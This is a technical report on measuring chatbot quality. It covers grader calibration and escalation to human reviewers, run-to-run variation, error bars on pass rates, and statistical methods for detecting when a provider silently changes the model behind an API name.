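Conformal intervals work even if the grader is biased or its errors follow no standard pattern, because a poor grader gets wide intervals. Afrin and Shihab note that Sheng and colleagues built such intervals for model graders' ratings in 2025. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the method returns a set of verdicts instead of an interval. If the set contains both "pass" and "fail", neither verdict can be ruled out at the chosen level of reliability.

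The guarantee assumes that the labelled answers and the new ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. This assumption may fail if the labels come from older questions or another chatbot's answers, or if the grader changes.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 80% of the answers are simple and their intervals contain the human mark 97% of the time, overall coverage is still 90% even if the intervals for the difficult 20% contain it only 62% of the time. A hospital that cares most about unusual cases should therefore calculate separate intervals for them, using labels from those cases.

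### When graders share their errors

Agreement among graders is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether graders do so in September 2026, using 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion from nine sets of human judgments. The graders were Jev and three fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On all seven sets that used rating scales, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For replies from AI assistants, agreement averaged 0.66 between two graders and 0.31 between a grader and the labels, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

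Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets and checked the three language models' verdicts on them. Of 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about half expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated the wrong answer 95% of the time. The Decider, which they added in October, gave a weaker version of the same result, with 86.5% repeated and 48% expected.

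Some of these "errors" may come from doubtful labels. Of the 72 confident errors in sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, such as when an essay deserves the top mark. If so, every grader that reads only the criteria will miss those conventions in the same way. Under either explanation, the evaluator can't assume that unanimous graders agree with the people whose judgment they are supposed to reproduce.

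Panels can still help when the individual graders are weak. On JudgeBench, Tian and colleagues found that a majority vote was right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best single grader that stated a number. When another model read the graders' reasons before deciding, the best result was 86%. But DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 85% by majority vote over ten of its own runs, so much of that gain may come from repetition rather than from using different models. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, no panel that took the middle verdict was clearly more accurate than its best member.

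### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

The most practical use of a confidence rating is to decide which verdicts a person should check. Developers of essay-scoring software did this long before chatbots. Burleigh cites the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which estimates how accurately it can score an essay and sends low-confidence cases to human raters.

In the worked example, suppose experts recheck the 40 verdicts rated 70%. They find 14 of the 26 errors, and the share of right verdicts rises from 74% to 88%. Rechecking 40 verdicts at random would find about 10 errors, so using the ratings to choose which verdicts to recheck saves some work. However, the experts miss the 12 errors among the verdicts rated 95% because they don't recheck those.

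The evaluator should use labelled verdicts to choose the threshold rather than take the ratings at face value. A rule that accepted everything rated 90% or more would accept 60 verdicts in this example, and one in five would be wrong. *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 method that Rao and Callison-Burch describe, uses a human-labelled sample to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. The sample must be representative of the verdicts to which the threshold will be applied. Recalibrating the ratings without choosing a new threshold can make results worse. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a recalibration fitted on other tasks pushed so many ratings below a fixed 50% threshold that the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the total penalty for errors and abstentions rose by more than 40%.

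Escalation can save money, but to catch errors it also requires a second grader that is better than the first on the difficult cases. Burleigh simulated sending Haiku's lowest-rated 7% of verdicts to the larger Claude Opus 4.6. This cost 76% less than having Opus grade everything, and overall kappa was nearly as high (0.802 compared with 0.819). On the escalated verdicts, Opus's kappa was only 0.47, compared with Haiku's 0.21. Rao and Callison-Burch found that passing Jev's doubtful verdicts to a fast language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, because the second model was mostly wrong on the same cases.

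Human reviewers are a better second stage for that purpose, but one reviewer may not be enough. Burleigh's graders gave lower ratings to the verdicts that divided the experts, so the cases that reach a human reviewer will include many on which reviewers disagree. Haiku's ratings were much less informative on the cases that divided the experts, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.88 on the unanimous ones. Having two or three people review each case independently, and recording any split, would be safer than treating one reviewer's opinion as the correct label.

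Reviewers should also see a random sample of the verdicts with high confidence ratings. An escalation rule accepts these verdicts without review, but in Rao and Callison-Burch's rating-scale tests, the language models were most likely to repeat Jev's errors where Jev's confidence was highest. The random sample also helps evaluators correct the overall score, which they can't do directly with human labels for doubtful verdicts alone.

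## Why the same test gives different scores on an unchanged model

An evaluator who runs the same test twice will usually get two different scores, even with a perfect grader. The provider may have changed the model in between, but scores also vary when the model is unchanged. One cause is *run-to-run variation*, which means differences between an unchanged model's answers to the same input. Most of it comes from random sampling of the model's output, and rounding in the provider's hardware adds a little more. Small differences in how the evaluator words a question can also change the score.

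### Random draws and small changes of wording

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often GPT-4o mini produced a new text across repeated runs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. At temperature zero, the number of distinct texts was about 24% of the number of runs when the prompt stayed the same and 57% when it varied slightly. Scores vary much less than the texts do, because two different texts can earn the same grade.

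Changing the wording of a test affects scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tried 100 versions of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Within a subject, the best and worst versions differed by about 10% on average, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. In their own test, Didenko and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between two defensible courses of action. Changing the topic, role or language could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same. A test with one wording is therefore better evidence that model A beats model B than that model A is right 80% of the time.

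Repeating a question in the same words doesn't show how much a model's answers depend on the wording. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. An evaluator who can collect ten answers per question will usually learn more by asking it in five wordings, twice each, than by asking it in one wording ten times.

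### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero. The software always takes the top-scoring token, but the token scores can change slightly between runs.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits than this in some formats and about as few in others, and a model's token scores come from a very large number of these sums.

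The order of addition can depend on how many requests the provider is handling. Providers process requests from different customers together, in a *batch*, to use the hardware efficiently. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The tester cannot see or control the batch size.

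The resulting changes in token scores are tiny and usually harmless, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. If "6" has a score of 2.001 and "13" has a score of 2.000, a shift of 0.002 can put "13" ahead. The software then picks a different date, and the rest of the answer may change too, because every later token depends on the text so far.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes the variation to batching and rejects the popular explanation that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time. The computation is repeatable if the whole batch is the same, but a customer's request is processed alongside different requests each time.

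Thinking Machines tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

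This is strong evidence for the batch explanation, because the company changed only the order of addition and the variation disappeared. It is weaker evidence about scores, because Queens is part of New York City and a grader checking the birthplace would pass either version. An outside evaluator can't apply the fix to a closed model, and providers have a reason not to use it, since it slows the service. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix and 26 without it. Anthropic warns in its documentation, as quoted by Didenko and colleagues, that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

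*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) confirmed that token choices change when the top two scores are nearly tied. It compared a small Qwen model's choices when the model processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 (0.19%) changed. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. No choices changed when the model processed the texts alone a second time.

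At a rate of 0.19%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have about an 85% chance of containing at least one flip if flips were independent, while a five-token answer would have about a 1% chance. The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In one test, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half the steps for texts of 256 tokens, but at none for texts of 512. A tester who tried only the longer texts might wrongly conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable.

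Rounding also matters at higher temperatures, though the random draw usually matters far more. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that rounding shifts token probabilities most when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and very little when they are close to 0 or 1.

The temperature setting has no effect on some models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, cites DeepSeek's documentation that setting the temperature on its reasoning model causes no error but changes nothing. An evaluator could therefore report that a test ran at temperature zero when the setting was never applied. Sending a few prompts several times before the main test is an easy way to notice this.

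### How uncertain a pass rate is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that the evaluator might have asked. If a share *p* of *n* independent questions pass, the standard error of the pass rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a pass rate of 80% on 300 prompts, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so the interval extends about 4.5 points either way, from 75.5% to 84.5%.

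This interval covers two kinds of chance, the choice of questions and the random draw of each answer. If $x_i$ is the model's probability of passing question *i*, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[x(1-x)]}{n}$$

The Var(*x*) term comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the other term comes from the random draws.

Suppose the model always passes 210 of the 300 prompts, always fails 30, and passes the other 60 half the time. Its average is 80%, Var(*x*) is 0.11, and the random draws contribute 0.05. If the evaluator repeats the test with the same prompts, only the 60 uncertain answers can change. The score will usually stay within 2.5 points of 80%, and in 95% of cases, two runs will differ by less than about 3.6 points. A newspaper that repeated this test and found a 3-point drop would have no good evidence that the model had become worse.

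### Why repeated answers are not new questions

If the evaluator asks each of the 300 prompts ten times, there are 3,000 answers to grade. Putting *n* = 3,000 into the formula gives a margin of 1.4 points, which is far too narrow. A model that always fails a question will fail it all ten times, and the last nine failures add no information about how it handles other questions.

Miller recommends averaging the ten answers to each prompt, then calculating the standard error from the 300 averages. In the example, the margin becomes 3.8 points, down from 4.5. More repeats would hardly narrow it further, because the differences between questions remain.

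A formula from survey research, which Didenko and colleagues also cite, shows how much the repeats are worth. If there are *m* answers per question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, the evaluator should divide the number of answers by

$$1 + \rho(m-1)$$

Here ρ is 0.11/0.16, or 0.69, and *m* is 10, so the divisor is 7.2. The 3,000 answers are worth about 417 independent ones.

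A model can also fail several questions for the same reason. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller accounted for this with *clustered standard errors*, which treat each group of related questions as a unit, and the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same caution applies to the 151,872 answers in IFPG's election study, many of which concerned the same candidates or the same state's rules.

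### Comparing two models on the same questions

Giving two models the same questions makes the comparison sharper, because some questions are hard for both and some are easy for both. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores on a question, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(s_A-s_B) = \text{Var}(s_A)+\text{Var}(s_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(s_A,s_B)$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which they usually do.

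Suppose model A passes 240 of 300 prompts and model B passes 225, a difference of 5 points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 points, so B might be better. If the evaluator instead compares the models prompt by prompt, and finds that A alone passed 27, B alone passed 12, and both had the same result on the other 261, the paired interval is about 1 to 9 points, which favours A. Evaluators should publish results for each prompt, because readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two overall percentages.

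Small differences still need many questions. Miller estimates that 969 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in an example where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. He made an arithmetic error, and his formula gives 727. Both numbers are well above the 300 questions in the earlier example.

### The case against temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated scores more alike, but Miller advises against doing this to get a more precise result unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

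His example is a true/false test in which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. If the evaluator averages many samples at temperature 1, each question's score approaches the model's chance of getting it right, such as 0.3 or 0.8, and the variance of these scores is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so a question scores 1 if the model's chance of being right is above one half and 0 if it is below. Half the questions then score 1 and half score 0, for a variance of 1/4. With 300 questions, the margin is 3.3 points for the averaged samples and 5.7 points at temperature zero.

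A single sample per question at temperature 1 also has a variance of 1/4, with 1/12 from the questions and 1/6 from the random draws. In this example, one run at temperature zero is therefore as precise as one at temperature 1. But at temperature zero the evaluator can't make the score more precise by repeating the run, because the second answer to each question will nearly always match the first. The repeated scores look stable, but the uncertainty about other questions is as large as before.

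Testing at temperature zero can also shift the average score. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1. Its average score at temperature 1 is 67%. Its chance is above one half on three quarters of the questions, so its score at temperature zero is 75%. A company that tested the model at temperature zero but planned to run it at temperature 1 would overestimate its accuracy.

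The argument against temperature zero is weaker when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each question, since the setting then changes few scores. It also applies less well to long answers, where choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to the more likely verdict. Some tasks also need stable outputs. In *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) used temperature zero to choose sentences that fooled several models, so that the choice would not depend on a single random sample. To score the grammar test, they ran each model once at temperature zero and three times at its default temperature, and reported both. This is a sensible compromise, although three runs give only a rough idea of the variation.

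### Average accuracy and consistency

Suppose a chatbot gives the right registration deadline 90% of the time. It may always get 90% of the deadlines right and the rest wrong, or it may get each deadline right nine times in ten. The average is the same, but asking again helps only in the second case. If four voters ask about the same deadline, the chance that all four get the right answer is 90% in the first case and 66% in the second.

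*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured average accuracy and consistency separately. The test has 544 prompts with tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every prompt six times.

The researchers estimated consistency as the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. A model that answers a prompt correctly five times out of six has an accuracy of 83%, but only a one-in-three chance that all four drawn answers are correct. A family of four prompts passes only if all 16 drawn answers, four per prompt, are correct.

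| Model | One try | Four repeats of one prompt | Four repeats of all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeats and variants. Part of that drop occurs because small error rates compound over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have passed about 70% of the families. It passed 92% because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts, which it got wrong almost every time.

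Across all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right. Kelly and colleagues also found that when one of the top 12 models failed on any of the four prompts in a family, it usually failed on only one, so an evaluator who tested a single version would often have missed the problem.

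Arbitrary sensitivity to wording doesn't explain all of this, because the variants sometimes change the correct answer and some seem harder than others in the same family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The researchers also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, so the percentages don't describe how often these models fail on everyday questions.

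A model's settings can change its consistency more than its accuracy. Reasoning effort, for example, controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. When Kelly and colleagues raised it from low to high for Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's accuracy on one try rose from 91% to 96%, while its score for whole families rose from 63% to 81%. An evaluator who doesn't record this setting could easily mistake a change in the setting for a change in the model.

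## How to tell whether the model behind a name has changed

*Drift* is a change over time in the answers people get under the same model or product name. An unchanged model's answers also vary from run to run, so an evaluator who suspects drift has to show that the new answers differ from the old ones by more than that variation.

### Causes of drift

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, list many changes that can alter a model's answers. They fall into a few groups:

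- *New weights.* The provider may fine-tune the model or replace it. On January 29, 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open models, redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.
- *Altered instructions or filters.* On three occasions in 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of the Grok chatbot on X. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.
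- *Compression.* Providers can save money by *quantizing* a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. This slightly changes every token score.
- *Sampling settings.* A new default temperature changes the answers, and so does a new penalty for repeating words.
- *Routing and serving faults.* Requests can reach a wrongly configured server, or a software bug can corrupt the choice of tokens.

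A chat product's answers can also drift because its search tool or data feeds change. Evaluators can rarely tell from the answers alone which of these causes is responsible.

### GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse, and a study in July appeared to prove them right. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 on questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in the first version of the paper, and from 84.0% to 51.1% in the revised version of October 2023.

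The difference between the two versions comes from the questions. The first test had 500 numbers, all of them prime. The revised test added 500 composite numbers, which are those that have smaller factors. The revised paper's breakdown of right and wrong answers gives these accuracies:

| Numbers | March snapshot | June snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
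| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June snapshot called nearly every number composite. A program that always answers "composite" would score 0% on the first test and 50% on the second, so the first test mostly measured which answer the model tended to guess.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, had noticed the missing composites soon after the first version appeared. Their newsletter article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a test of the same models on 500 composites with no factor below 30, so the last digit could not show that a number was composite. The March snapshot of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both snapshots were guessing, with the March snapshot favoring "prime" and the other favoring "composite".

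The March snapshot's 70% on the revised paper's composites probably isn't evidence of real skill. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March snapshot. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but the score is no evidence that it did anything more than check the last digit.

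The prompt also asked the model to think step by step. The March snapshot did, and its replies averaged 638 characters, while the June snapshot's averaged four. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou left that instruction out, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June one 51.0%. Most of the 33-point fall therefore happened because the June snapshot didn't follow the instruction.

The results of a second test in the revised paper are harder to dismiss as guessing. It asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Always giving the same count would be right about a third of the time. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it scored 27.0% and 32.0%. So the June snapshot was no worse at answering immediately, but it had stopped writing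 out the steps that produced the high score.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its *behaviour*, what it does with a particular prompt. They argue that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Providers don't repeat this stage for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and mostly changes behaviour. A lower score on one fixed prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost a capability. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the capability.

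They are right about what the study shows. Their argument from pre-training is weaker, because it assumes that the provider kept the same underlying model, and the Mistral case shows that a provider can change the model and keep the name. To show that GPT-4 had kept its ability to count happy numbers, somebody would have to find a prompt that let the June snapshot do as well as the March one. Failing to find such a prompt wouldn't prove that the ability was lost, since one might still exist.

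The distinction matters less to people who rely on one prompt. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% over the same three months. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June snapshot had only added text around the code, and that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised paper's definition also requires the code to pass tests. The extra text, which a person can delete in seconds, will break software that runs the output automatically. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that users come to trust a model, "and then the behavior changes without you knowing".

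An evaluator should report a fall in score as a change in behaviour on the stated prompts. Before claiming a loss of capability, the evaluator should try several other prompts on both versions.

The 2023 study also can't show that OpenAI altered a model in secret, because its two snapshots had different dates and OpenAI presented them as different versions. The study doesn't show whether a model changes while its name and date stay the same.

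### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Two years later, users of Claude complained that its answers had got worse, and this time they were right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in August and September 2025. None of them involved a change to the model's weights.

On August 5, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

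The second fault, a misconfiguration that began on August 25, sometimes gave high probabilities to absurd tokens, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer. The third came from new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

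Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. The company says this was because the tests were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token doesn't always spoil the final answer. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month.

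An outside tester would have had little chance of noticing. If misrouting made an answer 20 percentage points less likely to pass, then with 0.8% of requests misrouted, the pass rate would fall by 0.16 points. Even in the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, it would fall by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5-point margin of error on a test of 300 prompts with a pass rate of 80%.

A user whose first request reached the wrong server was likely to stay on it for later messages, but the calculation above assumes that misrouted requests were scattered at random. One tester might have got mostly degraded answers while another got none, so two careful testers could have published different but accurate scores for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same week. The misrouting rate also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Spreading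 a test over several days, sessions and accounts reduces the risk of an unrepresentative score.

The postmortem is detailed and unflattering, so it is good evidence of what went wrong. Anthropic also says that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot check this.

### Testing for a change

Detecting drift is a standard problem in statistics. The evaluator collects answers to the same prompts at two different times and tests the *null hypothesis* that both sets came from the same distribution.

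The evaluator calculates a number that measures how different the two sets of answers are, then uses a *permutation test* to estimate how large that number would get by chance. This involves pooling all the answers, shuffling them into two new sets, recalculating the number, and repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If only 1% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original, the *p-value* is 0.01.

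The evaluator chooses a false-alarm rate in advance, often 1% or 5%, and reports a change when the p-value falls below it. The *power* of the test is the probability that it detects a real change. An evaluator who tests often needs a stricter rule, because an hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year. The methods below differ mainly in what they compare.

#### Comparing whole answers

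Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts themselves. If *y* and *y′* are old answers to a prompt, *z* and *z′* are new ones, and *k* measures how similar two answers are, the distance between the sets is

$$\text{E}[k(y,y')] + \text{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\text{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Suppose a model always answers a question "yes" or "no", and it used to answer "yes" 90% of the time but now does so 60% of the time. Let *k* be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two old answers match with probability 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58, or 0.18. If the model had not changed, the distance would be zero apart from chance.

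Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden *watermark*, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It was much weaker against the mildest form of compression. It also lost power when it compared characters instead of tokens, which is often necessary because many services return only text.

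In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 endpoints on which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some were as far from the original as an entirely different model would have been. Each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses this.)

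#### Comparing features of the writing

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduce each text to a few measurements, such as its number of words or how positive it sounds. For each measurement they apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|$$

If 40% of the old answers and 65% of the new ones have at most 100 words, and the gap is smaller at every other length, then *D* is 0.25.

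The researchers mixed texts from two OpenAI models to imitate a gradual switch. With 11,000 texts in each set, a test of word count detected a 3-point change in the mixture in 97% of comparisons, but never a 2-point change. At $12 per million tokens, a set of that size would cost about $37. A complete switch would be much easier to detect. The test's usual threshold implies that a few dozen texts would be enough for these two models, because their answers differed so much in length.

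The method also detects altered instructions. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write three sets of 3,000 book reviews, and before one set they secretly told it that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, although individual reviews looked normal. Telling the model that it was the brightest and happiest also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test therefore detected the changes, but their direction was not a reliable guide to the hidden instructions.

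#### Tracking token probabilities

Where a service returns token probabilities, a tester can detect changes with hardly any text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The service returns the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over many requests. If token *i* has an average of $\bar{a}_i$ before and $\bar{b}_i$ after, and *K* tokens appear in the lists, the difference is

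$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}|\bar{a}_i-\bar{b}_i|$$

One arbitrary letter is enough because fine-tuning and compression usually change all of a model's weights, and so affect its responses to nearly any prompt. Gao and colleagues saw this effect when they fine-tuned a model on computer code and detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles.

Chauvin and colleagues compared the methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. They measured how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones by AUROC. Tracking token probabilities scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a 100-question algebra test and 0.670 for model equality testing. Model equality testing did worse than in the paper that introduced it because many of the changes were tiny, such as a single step of fine-tuning.

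The main drawback is limited access to token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. They were available for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but not for Claude or OpenAI's reasoning models.

From mid-2025, the researchers checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When asked about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details and two other providers did not reply. The data are not enough to determine how many of the 37 had an innocent cause. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because the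 service made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text.

#### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

Chauvin's group achieved similar sensitivity from text alone in their 2026 paper. Their method uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probabilities. At temperature zero, rounding errors then determine which token the model returns, so repeated requests produce a mixture of the two. After even a small change in the weights, repeated requests usually return only one of them.

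If the two tokens' scores differ by *d*, the probability of the first at temperature *T* is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

When two tokens are tied, *p* is 50%. Raising *d* by 0.1 increases *p* to only 52.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 73% at 0.1 and more than 99.9% at 0.01. If one token already leads by 1, the same change has no visible effect at a low temperature. A low temperature therefore makes tied prompts extremely sensitive to changes in the model, but ordinary prompts become almost useless for detecting them.

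To find tied prompts, the researchers sent many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one first token. They collected 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, and three new answers to each at every later check. If the model is unchanged and both tokens are equally likely, all three answers to one prompt match a quarter of the time. Under the same assumptions, this happens for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks, so that result is strong evidence of a change.

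This method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine small models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Chauvin and colleagues also ran model equality testing at temperature zero, which reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, the replacement of the Mistral model.

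These results may not carry over to the best-known closed models. The larger survey, which found tied prompts on more than 70% of 131 endpoints, excluded any endpoint with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens. GPT-4.1, at $7.50 on that measure, would have been too expensive to include. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token. For the same reason, it will fail on closed models that hide their reasoning. It could also work poorly on models that ignore the temperature setting.

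| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, ten answers per prompt | $146 a year | 77% power against compression and watermarks; AUC of 0.67 on small changes |
| Features of the writing | Text, often thousands of answers | About $37 per set of 11,000 | 97% of 3-point changes in a mixture |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year | AUC of 0.92 on small changes |
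| Nearly tied prompts | First token at temperature zero | $2.20 a year | AUC of 0.90 on small changes |

The yearly costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices. The AUCs in the last two rows come from different sets of altered models, so the small gap between them means little.

### Why closed models are harder to check

Gao and colleagues could say that a company was not serving the Llama model it advertised, because Meta had published the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run those weights and compare the answers with the company's.

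Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, test whether a service is running a model whose weights are published. For each prompt, they take one answer from the service and generate many more from the published weights. They score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the published model, then find where the service's answer ranks among the others. If the service is using the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. A cluster of unusually high or low ranks across prompts indicates a different model. The test needs only one request per prompt and can use ordinary questions, so a dishonest provider would struggle to detect it and switch to the genuine model to answer.

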